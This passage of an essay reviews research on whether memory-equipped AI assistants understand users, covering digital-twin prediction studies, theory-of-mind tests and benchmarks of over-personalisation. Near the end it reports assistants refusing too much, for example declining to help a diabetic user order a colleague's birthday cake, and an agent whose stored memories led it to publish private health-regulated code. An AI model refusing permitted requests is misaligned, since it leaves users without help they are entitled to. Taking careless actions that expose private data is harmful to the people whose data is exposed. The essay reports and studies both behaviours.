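The researchers then invited the same people to join 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them did at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes that the team had registered in advance, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Many of the studies used new material, which made it less likely that the results were in the model's training text. The twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions, as did versions of the model given less information.

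| What the model knew | Accuracy | Gap closed between chance and perfection | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0% | 0.001 |
| The question, but nothing about the person | 0.734 | 28.3% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 31.5% | 0.145 |
| The full profile | 0.748 | 32.1% | 0.197 |

The third column applies the formula with chance as the floor and 1 as the ceiling:

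$$\frac{0.748 - 0.629}{1 - 0.629} = \frac{0.119}{0.371} = 32.1\%, \qquad \frac{0.746 - 0.629}{1 - 0.629} = \frac{0.117}{0.371} = 31.5\%$$

Adding the other 486 answers in the full profile to the demographics therefore closed about half a percentage point more of the gap, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the twins' advantage over random answers came from general patterns in how people respond, which the model had learned before it received any information about the individual.

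The last column is more encouraging. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated whether the people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers. The full profile clearly beat demographics on this measure, with an average correlation of 0.197 against 0.145. A correlation of 0.197 is still weak, and they compare it to the one between height and intelligence. Some of the weakness will be due to people's own inconsistency, since the correlations aren't adjusted for it.

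Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how the profile improved the correlation without improving accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they lack control, one at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. Twins given only the demographics might both answer 3, missing by one point each. Twins given full profiles might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but still misses by one point each. The real answers to that question showed a similar pattern. The full profile raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

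So the profiles did contain information about individuals, and the model made some use of it. If every twin errs in the same direction, researchers can measure the error on a few people and subtract it for the rest. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tried a correction like this on personality questionnaires, and it removed most of the difference between the twins' average scores and the humans'. A shop looking for the customers most likely to buy a tent may only need to rank them correctly. But an assistant deciding whether to accept an invitation for Ruth has to get her answer right, and correctly ranking her as less sociable than her neighbour isn't enough for that.

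Besides the constant error, the twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the answer of a twin with a full profile was 0.252 of the scale away from that of the person it was imitating, but only 0.175 away from that of the model given no information about the person, and 0.132 away from that of the model given only demographics. The profile had moved the model away from its default answer, but not far enough. The twins' answers were also too rational and too well informed, and they were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

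Changing the method made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Pro, as well as a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the profiles. The highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

### Retest scores and the part that belongs to one person

The earlier project on the same people had produced a much more favourable number. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, kept back 88 of the questions, built twins from the others, and put the 88 to the participants a second time. The twins scored 71.72 percent and the people themselves 81.72 percent, so the twins were about 88 percent as accurate as a retest. But random answers scored 59.17 percent, and by the same division they would be 72 percent as accurate as a retest. With chance as the floor and the retest as the ceiling, the twins closed 55.7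 percent of the gap:

$$\frac{71.72 - 59.17}{81.72 - 59.17} = \frac{12.55}{22.55} = 55.7\%$$

Toubia and colleagues did not compare the twins with a demographic baseline, so some of this 55.7 percent may reflect only each participant's demographic group.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses the same data to isolate the part of each answer that is specific to the individual. It subtracts the average answer to each question from each person's answer, leaving only the differences between people. Of this variation, 38.8 percent was noise that changed between the two occasions, 6.4 percent came from a person's general tendency to answer high or low, and 54.8 percent was stable and specific to one person's view of one question. A person's own earlier answer to the question recovered 58 percent of this last part, while the twin, which had not seen that answer, recovered 10 percent.

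This may explain why hundreds of personality questions helped the twins so little. If most of what distinguishes Ruth from other people is specific to particular questions, then her being conscientious and rather anxious is little help in predicting whether she would pay £4 for a certain brand of soup.

Zhang and Ma ran the same held-back tasks with six other models and got similar accuracy, between 67.8 and 72.0 percent. Their two kinds of correlation gave different results for the same answers. When they compared people with one another on a single question, as Peng's team did, most correlations were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than for random answers. When they followed one person across many questions, the correlations were medium to large. This second kind can be high even for a twin given no information about the person. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly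 that they love their children than that they enjoy queuing, so a twin's answers that follow this common pattern will correlate well with almost anyone's.

### When rich information does help

The most favourable evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on current issues. Park and colleagues built agents from the transcripts and used them to predict the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They first reported that the agents were 85 percent as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers two weeks later. They have since revised the paper and rerun the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

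| Basis for the prediction | Exact answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics were hardly better than always choosing the commonest answer. With demographics as the floor and the retest as the ceiling, the interview alone closed 47 percent of the gap, and the interview and survey together closed 65 percent:

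$$\frac{72.8 - 60.4}{79.5 - 60.4} = \frac{12.4}{19.1} = 65\%$$

This is good evidence that a model can predict an individual. Park and colleagues also repeated Peng's comparison with a model that knew nothing about the person, and got the opposite result. The simulation with the richest data agreed with the real person on 73 percent of answers and with the generic model on 64 percent. A random fifth of the interview was enough for 67.1 percent accuracy, so a model may not need two hours of conversation to learn something useful about someone. Three of the researchers founded a company that develops such simulations after the study had been designed and its data collected.

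The newer model may account for part of the difference from Peng's results, but the questions and the scoring probably matter more. Park's team counted only exact matches, so a twin got no partial credit for a safe answer in the middle of the scale. They also asked about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, which the interviews and the other survey answers had often touched on. They removed questions that duplicated the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Peng's team asked about new situations that the profile might not have touched on.

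When the task moved further from the data in Park's own study, two hours of someone's life story did not help the model predict how generous they would be. Participants played five games for real money, in which they could share with a stranger or keep more for themselves. The simulation with both the interview and the survey missed their choices by an average of 0.29 of the scale, compared with 0.27 for the demographic simulation and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express, but not how those values translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

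Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, also found that detailed data helped. They used a German survey that asked each participant more than 900 questions about work, health, housing, family and migration. For 500 people, they held back 183 questions and gave three openly available models varying amounts of the rest.

| Model | Accuracy, demographics only | Accuracy, full data | Correlation, demographics only | Correlation, full data |
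|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.748 | 0.788 | 0.362 | 0.502 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.717 | 0.767 | 0.299 | 0.590 |

As in Peng's study, additional data improved correlation more than accuracy, but both gains were much larger here. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose the held-back questions at random from the same survey, so the model might have had to predict an answer about someone's heating from a profile that included other answers about their home. This is closer to filling in gaps in a form than to predicting what someone would do in a new situation. The skill is still useful for an assistant, which will often need to infer one practical fact about its user from several others.

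### Predicting what people buy

Survey answers are easy to score but aren't quite the same as behaviour. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the histories of real Amazon customers who had each reviewed many products over several years. A model received a customer's past purchases, star ratings and reviews, then had to predict the customer's rating of another product, rank several products by how much the customer would want them, or write the customer's review.

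Customers' past reviews helped GPT-5 predict their ratings when the reviews were relevant. With no history, its predictions for kitchen and household products were off by an average of 0.43 stars. With the same customers' reviews of electronics, the average error fell to 0.30 stars. The customers' book reviews helped much less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judge a kettle and a pair of headphones by similar standards, such as durability and brand, which have little to do with novels. Predicting which product a customer wanted most was harder. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5's first choice scored about 0.45 for household products and 0.15 for books. The best memory system they tried raised the score for books to 0.23.

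Comparing predictions made with and without a customer's history shows that the model got something from the reviews, but not what. A customer who gives nearly everything five stars is easy to predict, and a model might reduce its error a good deal just by picking up that habit. That would be real but limited knowledge of an individual. Zhang and colleagues' main results include no comparison with a program that repeats each customer's average rating, which would show whether the models had learned anything more. They also include no demographic baseline, and a purchase is hard to retest.

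### How well people know one another

These scores look less disappointing when compared with how well people know each other. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared Facebook users' descriptions of their own personalities with the judgements of people who knew them. The correlation was 0.27 for work colleagues, 0.49 for the average judge and 0.58 for spouses. A statistical model that used only the pages each person had "liked" reached 0.56. We can't compare these figures directly with the 0.197 for Peng's twins, because a personality score averages many answers and is more reliable than a single answer.

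Medical decisions are a closer comparison, since relatives sometimes have to choose treatment for patients who cannot speak for themselves. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies that asked patients what they would want in various situations and asked their chosen relatives to predict the answers. The relatives were right 68 percent of the time. Smucker and colleagues had found in 2000 that predicting the most common preference among elderly patients worked about as well as asking relatives. A husband of forty years may therefore predict his wife's treatment choices no better than someone who knows only what most elderly patients prefer, though we would hesitate to say that he doesn't know her.

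Predicting one person's answers is hard, so a low score on unfamiliar questions doesn't show that an assistant knows less than a friend would. A fair comparison would have a spouse and a model predict the same answers, which these studies of twins did not attempt. Predicting answers may also capture only part of what we value in someone who knows us. The husband might guess wrong about whether his wife would want a ventilator and still be able to say what she is afraid of.

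Guessing what another person is thinking is harder than it seems, even for people who know each other well. The psychologist William Ickes filmed pairs of people talking, then had each person watch the recording and write down what they had been thinking at particular moments. Their partners tried to guess those thoughts. Strangers scored about 20 percent on his accuracy scale, and close friends and married couples scored about a third.

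### From the right answer to the right reason

A digital twin might correctly predict that Ruth will refuse a Sunday call, on the grounds that women with her job usually do. Her actual reason might be that she promised her daughter Sundays would be different. Both explanations give the same prediction until the daughter leaves for university, when Ruth may no longer have that reason to refuse.

Most twins offer no explanation that researchers could check. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) notes that how a model gets from a person's earlier answers to a prediction usually remains implicit. The paper proposes a method that records which answers the model used, in what context, and in which direction they moved the prediction. This record would help someone audit the twin, but it explains the prediction rather than the person. A record that the model relied on Ruth's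 conscientiousness score could be accurate even if conscientiousness had nothing to do with her refusal.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested explanations directly in *KnowMe-Bench*. They needed a long record of someone's life that included the person's thoughts, so they used novels: Karl Ove Knausgård's *My Struggle*, Elena Ferrante's Neapolitan novels and Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. They changed the names, put the flashbacks into chronological order and wrote 2,580 questions at three levels.

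Questions at the first level are about facts, such as who was present or how long something lasted, and include trick questions that the model should decline to answer. Second-level questions are about how events connect, such as what sight or sound set off a memory. Third-level questions require insight into the narrator, such as why their behaviour contradicts their feelings and what motives or principles recur throughout their life. Three human experts answered questions at all three levels, and GPT-4o marked their answers the same way as the models'. The table gives the average score out of 100 at each level for some of the systems tested.

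| | Facts | Connections | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 96.5 | 88.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, no memory system | 63.7 | 44.8 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5-mini with MemOS | 69.0 | 50.2 | 22.1 |
| Gemini-3 Pro with MemOS | 56.7 | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with MemOS | 55.3 | 43.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B with A-Mem | 48.4 | 22.2 | 48.5 |

MemOS keeps a chronological log, and A-Mem, which Ma and colleagues also tested, keeps linked notes. In their summary, Wu and colleagues say the best model scored 22.6 for insight, but their detailed results include scores about twice as high. There is a gap between models and experts at every level, and it is usually widest for insight.

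Recalling facts and explaining motives also turned out to be partly separate abilities. GPT-5-mini had the best scores for facts and some of the worst for insight. Adding Mem0, which stores extracted facts, raised its score for picking out details from 65.4 to 73.2, but its score on questions about motives and principles rose only from 19.6 to 20.8. With A-Mem, Qwen3-32B had the highest insight score of any system but scored just 16 on questions about time. A system that doesn't know whether a quarrel came before or after someone left home probably doesn't understand why they left. The high insight score may instead reflect interpretive language in A-Mem's notes that the marker rewarded.

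The marking scheme makes this more likely. For full marks, an answer had to capture the "core metaphors" of the reference answer, so the test partly measures skill at literary criticism. A model could give a sensible account of a motive and still lose marks for leaving out a metaphor. Ferrante's narrator also can't settle a disagreement by telling us whether she recognises the reasons the experts gave for her, whereas Ruth could. But few users will tell an assistant as much about their inner lives as Proust's narrator tells his readers. Even with this much information, the models did badly, though all of them date from 2025 and newer ones may do better.

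*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied only ten people, but they were real users of an AI companion who agreed to release their conversations, which lasted 36 to 120 days. For each user, the researchers prepared a description of how the person thinks, feels and makes decisions, and linked every entry to the messages that supported it. Three AI agents, including one that ran on Claude Opus 5.5, then read the whole history and wrote their own descriptions.

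The agents recovered 86 to 89 percent of the entries in the reference descriptions, but only 56 to 59 percent of what they wrote matched those descriptions. For every hundred entries they recovered, they added another seventy or eighty that did not match. In one illustration, a user mentions applying for a job they have doubts about. A companion that has misread the user congratulates them, while one that has read them correctly responds to their reasons for applying.

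Some of the extra entries may be true, even though the conversation didn't adequately support them. Models also helped write the reference descriptions, and a person's messages can suggest more than a cautious editor would write down. The agents' errors were also very consistent. Each agent agreed with its own repeated attempts at a level of 0.93 to 0.95, where 1 is complete agreement. Different agents also matched each other's descriptions (0.86 to 0.88) much more closely than they matched the reference. So if three assistants give Ruth the same explanation for why she works late, they may just share an assumption about why people like her usually work late.

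Neither experiment tested the other half of grasping a person's reasons, which is knowing what would change if circumstances did. Wu's questions concern what happened and what it meant, and Behnam's group deliberately left out predicting future behaviour. The studies of twins do test predictions, but they don't change one of a person's reasons and check whether the twin's answer changes with the person's. Current assistants would probably do poorly at this, because Ma and colleagues found that the stores they tested preserved past episodes much less well than preferences, and a person's reasons often come from those episodes.

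## Whether an assistant knows when a remembered fact matters

An assistant can correctly remember that a user is vegetarian and still use the fact badly. If he asks for a dinner recipe, the assistant should suggest only vegetarian dishes. But his diet should not affect the answer when he asks for a short history of the meat trade. An answer that keeps returning to the ethics of slaughter, or ends by recommending a lentil stew, would be worse than one from an assistant with no memory.

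That second mistake, over-personalisation, is using remembered facts where they are irrelevant, unwelcome or harmful to the answer. The "Half Moon Bay" sign in Willison's picture of his dog is a mild case. The opposite mistake is under-use, as when the assistant suggests roast lamb to the vegetarian. Both can happen with facts that are true and up to date. To avoid them, an assistant has to judge what the user is trying to do, so using facts appropriately seems closer to understanding than recalling them does.

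### Stating a belief and acting on it

Psychologists study a related ability, theory of mind, which is working out what other people believe, want or feel. Their best-known test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A child watches a character put chocolate in a cupboard and leave the room. While the character is away, someone moves the chocolate to another cupboard. The child then has to say where the character will look for it. The right answer is the first cupboard, because the character doesn't know about the move, but very young children tend to choose the second.

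Language models began to pass such tests a few years ago. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written tasks as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman found that an earlier model, GPT-3.5, in many cases failed a story it had passed once he altered it. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the finder could see the popcorn. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 86 and 90 out of 100 on false-belief stories, depending on the measure.

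Being able to say what someone believes is no guarantee of acting suitably on it, however. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind. They had language models play a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. They measured literal ability by how often a model predicted the opponent's next move. For functional ability they used regret, the points a player loses by not playing as well as possible:

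$$\text{regret per round} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the player's score in round $t$, $r_t^{*}$ is the score of the best possible player, and $T$ is the number of rounds. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player who moves at random has an average regret of 1. Llama-2 70B Chat predicted the opponent's move correctly 92 percent of the time. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, its regret would have been 0.12. Its actual regret was 0.86, only slightly better than random play, and it could predict "rock" repeatedly without playing paper.

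Llama-2 dates from 2023, but newer models show a similar gap in a different test. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday situations, written by language models and selected by human annotators. In one, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould and whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. It is then told that she paid and has to say whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50 percent on each question.

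| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50 percent suggest that something misled the models. They seem to have judged Mary by what the reader knows about the mould instead of what she knows. Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question often helped. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the last question from 24.9 to 84.1 percent, though GPT-4o's rose only to 42.2 percent. Claude had the relevant knowledge but didn't reliably apply it without a reminder. An assistant can fail its user in the same way if it has a note that he is vegetarian but uses it only when he mentions his diet.

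GPT-5 is the newest model in those results, so 2026 models may do better. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still lists the gap between "knowing" and "doing" as a criticism of these tests. In a problem closer to the vegetarian's, researchers have tested whether 2026 models let a stored fact about the user change the answer only when it should, and whether they do so every time it should.

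### Remembered facts in answers that don't need them

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures over-personalisation with 1,700 questions for 20 users. It takes the users' histories from LoCoMo, the recall benchmark, treating one speaker in each pair as the user and the other as the assistant. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's interests. Others sound related but aren't really about the user, like the vegetarian's question about the meat trade. A third group tests whether the assistant gives much the same answer to a series of different questions, and a fourth tests whether memory makes it too ready to agree.

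They tested six models, each without memory and with four ways of adding it, for 30 configurations in total. Adding memory lowered each model's score by between 26.2 and 61.1 percent. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, where a higher score means less over-personalisation. The last column gives each system's recall score on LoCoMo.

| Memory | Unrelated questions | Questions that sound related | Overall | Recall |
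|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 83.1 | – |
| Plain search of past sessions | 77.6 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

The scores in the first row are near-perfect because an assistant with no memory has nothing to bring up, but they do show that the models could answer these questions without information about the user. MemU and MemOS, which organise what they store into summaries or profiles, recalled more than a plain search but also over-personalised more. Mem0 over-personalised more than a plain search too, even though it recalled hardly anything in this test, so an assistant can apparently have this problem without having a good memory.

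Hu and colleagues trace the problem to two causes: the memory systems returned memories even when none were relevant, and the models gave the retrieved memories too much weight. Language models compute attention scores, which control how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. Memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after the researchers corrected for length. High attention doesn't prove that a memory changed the answer, but it fits the results.

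A stricter search wouldn't be enough, because it could still retrieve memories that are close in meaning to a question but don't matter to the answer, such as "User is vegetarian" for a question about the meat trade. For the questions that sound related to a memory, the memories that MemU retrieved were on average about 80 percent similar in meaning to the question.

### How much each fact should count

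OP-Bench mostly tests whether an assistant can leave facts out, and the models it tested date from 2024 and 2025. *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for giving facts too much influence and for giving them too little. Each of its 1,500 test cases contains a request about health, coding or general matters, along with several passages of memory, each with several separate facts. For each fact, the model should either ignore it, let it support one part of the answer, or let it control a main conclusion. The vegetarian's diet should have no effect on a history of the meat trade, add a line about restaurants to a guide to Lisbon, and control a recipe.

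An LLM judge decides how much each fact actually influenced the response. With the levels numbered 0, 1 and 2, the amounts of over-use ($O$) and under-use ($U$) in a response are:

$$O = \sum_k \max(\text{actual}_k - \text{correct}_k,\, 0), \qquad U = \sum_k \max(\text{correct}_k - \text{actual}_k,\, 0)$$

A response is exactly right only if both are zero.

| Model | Exactly right | Over-used a fact | Under-used a fact |
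|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 28.4% | 53.3% | 35.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.0% | 68.7% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.0% | 68.3% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3% | 50.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 12.2% | 80.2% | 31.1% |

Most of the models over-used facts more often than they under-used them. The small Qwen3-8B under-used them more often, and it was exactly right slightly more often than the larger model in its family. Cao and colleagues suggest that each model has a general tendency to use or ignore remembered facts, and adjusts it too little to the request. This would explain why a model that makes few mistakes of one kind often makes many of the other.

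The test is strict, since a response fails if even one fact among many is misjudged. Cao's team also ran the models with extended reasoning switched off, which probably lowered the scores. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 96.7 percent of 150 decisions about how far a response had used a fact. But language models also set the correct level of use for each fact, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a fact should support an answer or control it. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that even the best model often made both kinds of mistake.

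Both kinds of mistake are more serious when a user asks for something that may be bad for them. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 synthetic people with detailed life stories, whose messages and calendar entries reveal facts about them indirectly. A pharmacy pickup and a recurring appointment, for example, might together suggest an illness that no message names. The 4,810 questions cover five tasks, the hardest of which involves requests that conflict with the person's circumstances, such as "Should I skip the little pill for a couple of days?" The model has to work out what the pill is for and then decide whether to comply, warn, ask a question, offer an alternative or refuse. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five models tested.

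| Task | Average score | Full marks in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in one app | 94.8% | 84.9% |
| Combine evidence from both apps | 86.0% | 59.1% |
| Keep track of a change | 72.9% | 30.8% |
| Infer a motive or other pattern | 74.5% | 32.4% |
| Respond to a risky or conflicting request | 64.2% | 4.8% |

An answer could lose marks for incomplete evidence as well as for the wrong decision, so the 4.8 percent doesn't mean that the model gave bad advice the rest of the time. But a user with a heart condition might well get good advice about the pill one day and worse advice on the same question the next. Across the models, 37.5 percent of failures on this task came from not recognising the constraint properly, and another 13.6 percent from refusing too much. An assistant that refuses too much also misjudges when a fact matters, for example if it knows a user has diabetes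 and won't help them order a birthday cake for a colleague.

Brown and colleagues put each person's complete record into the prompt, so bad retrieval can't explain these results. Irrelevant material doesn't seem to explain them either. When they increased it from the same amount as the evidence to two and a half times as much, average accuracy on the three harder tasks hardly changed, from 51.2 to 50.5 percent. The models often found some of the relevant facts but did not reliably work out what followed from them.

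### Fewer different answers

An assistant can also over-personalise without mentioning the user, by repeating the same few suggestions. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once expressed frustration about immigration and later asks for local news. If the assistant keeps suggesting bad news about foreigners, each answer may look reasonable, but the user gradually sees less of the other news.

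To measure this, they extracted 1,000 preferences from real conversations with chatbots. For each one they wrote an open question about the same kind of choice in a different situation. If someone liked to use Python for small cloud programs, for instance, the question might ask for a language to use in a quite different project. They asked each model the same question ten times, grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user, and calculated the entropy of the groups:

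$$H = -\sum_{j} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$. Entropy is 0 if all ten answers amount to the same thing, 1 if they split evenly between two groups, and about 3.3 if all ten are different.

Across six models and five memory systems, entropy was on average 34.1 percent lower with memory than without it. All ten answers fell into one group for about 34 percent of questions with memory, compared with 6 percent without. For OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, entropy was 1.46 without memory, 0.67 with Mem0, and 1.39 when the researchers instead gave it the user's complete history. On average across the models, the full history didn't narrow the answers at all, so having information about the user cannot by itself explain why the memory systems did.

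One explanation is that the complete history shows where a preference came from. The model can see that the user chose Python for one kind of job, whereas a stored note may record only that the user likes Python. Another is that the model overlooks the preference among dozens of other conversations, while a memory system picks it out and places it next to the question. In that case, leaving the preference out doesn't show that the model judged it irrelevant. Tan and colleagues found some support for this second explanation, since the narrowing generally became weaker as they added more unrelated conversations for the memory systems to process.

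Narrower answers aren't always worse. Someone who likes Python may be glad to hear about it again, and Tan's team accept that whether a preference applies is open to debate. Users who want more variety can't easily get it, though. Telling the models to give diverse answers had little effect. Rephrasing the question in ten different ways helped more, but the answers were still less varied than those from the same models without memory.

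### Changes in reasoning and in action

In the cases so far, a careful user could see the effect of memory by comparing answers. The effect is harder to notice when the conclusion still looks sensible but the model has reached it by weighing different things. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DRIFTLENS*, using 422 questions that have no single right answer but whose answers, according to human annotators, shouldn't depend on who is asking. In one example, about a dispute at work, a model might advise someone with no stored profile mainly about legal risk, but focus on validating the feelings of someone it has recorded as young or disabled.

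The researchers asked four models each question with and without a stated attribute, drawn from ten kinds that included age, occupation and disability. An LLM then labelled each step of the written reasoning with the value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or getting a task done, and the researchers measured how much the two sequences of labels differed. The attributes made a significant difference in all four models, while meaningless additions such as filler words and extra punctuation did not. The effect sizes ranged from about 0.35 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that the average difference had grown by one standard deviation, and were largest for Qwen3-4B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Disability and being transgender were among the attributes with the greatest effect, so if real assistants behave like this, their reasoning would change most for some of the people most exposed to stereotypes.

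The final answers often remained plausible, although human raters found them less helpful and more distracted. The study has two weaknesses as evidence about memory. Fang and colleagues measured the reasoning a model writes down, which may not be how it reached its answer. They also put the attribute directly before the question, which makes it look more like something the user wants considered than a note from last year would.

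The same tendencies can affect what an agent does. When an agent uses a tool, it chooses the settings, and users rarely check every one. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether a user's personal traits affect the settings for professional tasks to which those traits are irrelevant. In one of their 105 scenarios, an agent has to merge a large product catalogue and remembers that the user skims novels. The agent should choose a comprehensive check before the merge, but the memory may lead it to choose a quick one. Other scenarios involve traits like thrift and a relaxed attitude to risk, in fields including healthcare, finance and law.

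For each scenario, they compared an agent with these memories to one with equally detailed but neutral memories. They counted the share of critical settings that changed for the worse in each case, $r_{\text{trait}}$ and $r_{\text{neutral}}$, and took the difference as the effect of the trait:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{trait}} - r_{\text{neutral}}$$

Dabas and colleagues tested eight models. Neutral memories made between 5 and 12 percent of the settings worse, while memories of the traits made between 38 and 83 percent worse. These figures don't show how often this happens to real users, because the researchers repeatedly revised each scenario to make the effect as large as possible. They describe the result as a worst case. The memories also sometimes shared words with the settings, as when a user flies "economy" and the agent must choose a level of service. When the researchers swapped memories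 between scenarios to remove such overlaps, 85 percent of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41 percent in GPT-5.4.

Some real tools have settings with this vulnerability. Dabas's team scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged about a tenth of them. They copied 50 flagged tools into a safe test environment and were able to induce the problem in 42, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools. In one case, memories of a user's relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to publish a private collection of code that was covered by health-privacy law.

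The team also found a likely reason why memory systems make the problem hard to avoid. When three such systems selected what to store from conversations, they often dropped the personal setting of a remark and kept the preference as a general instruction. A remark about skimming novels on holiday might be stored as "User prefers quick reviews," which leaves the model with no record that the preference was about novels. The same loss of context turned Ruth's fortnight of late nights into a trait, but here it also removes the information about when the fact applies.

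### Whether better selection would solve the problem

Developers can prevent some of these faults by choosing more carefully which memories reach the model, but this works less well when a memory's relevance isn't obvious. Dabas and colleagues placed a small language model in front of the agent to filter out irrelevant memories, and it removed every harmful one in their scenarios. Those scenarios keep private life and work strictly apart, which makes the choice easy. The team then tried 50 harder cases in which the connection takes some thought. In one, a user who follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer wants help planning meals. The memory of the user's ethics doesn't mention food, but it matters because Singer's views on animals imply a vegetarian diet. On these cases the filter kept only 61 percent of the relevant memories and let through about 10 percent of the irrelevant ones.

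Other fixes involve a similar trade-off. Of those Hu and colleagues tried on OP-Bench, the best improved scores by up to 20 percent, but methods of this kind also cut recall by up to 8.5 percent. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings in the tool scenarios from 50 to 33 percent, still well above the 7 percent produced by neutral memories. No filter could have helped the models in P-ContextBench much, because their main difficulty was working out what the given facts required.

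Training the model itself looks more promising. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of examples of correct and incorrect memory use, with separate rewards and penalties for each kind of mistake. The share of responses that were exactly right rose from 15.3 to 67.9 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol without such training. Part of the gain may come from learning how the benchmark's labels are assigned, because the training and test cases came from the same process. But the trained model also did better on a separate benchmark, so it seems to have learned something more general. More familiar training methods tended to reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other. Qwen3-8B has eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and I expect larger models to improve at least as much with the same training.

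So the engineer is probably right that much of the problem can be fixed, but wrong to treat selection as simple sorting that comes before any understanding. To select the memory about Singer, a system has to know what he argues, infer what someone who agrees with him would eat, and recognize that this matters for the meal plan. If an assistant could do this reliably across many kinds of request, its makers could fairly claim that it uses what it remembers aptly.

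An assistant that usually knows when a remembered fact matters may still not grasp its users' reasons. Suppose one user gave up meat because of how farms treat animals, and another after a heart attack. If both ask for advice about winter boots, the first user's diet is relevant because she may not want leather, but the second user's isn't. If both ask for a cheese fondue recipe, the second user's reason matters more. A well-trained assistant might learn that "vegetarian" usually matters for food and sometimes for clothes, and get most requests right while treating both users the same way. If it has stored only "User is vegetarian" for each, it would have to ask them why.

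## Why users feel understood

Both of those vegetarians might be delighted with an assistant that remembers their diet, suggests recipes they like and praises their willpower. Each could feel understood by it even though it can't tell them apart. De Regt's distinction allows that people can feel understood without being understood, and psychologists knew how to produce this effect long before chatbots existed.

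### A description that fits everyone

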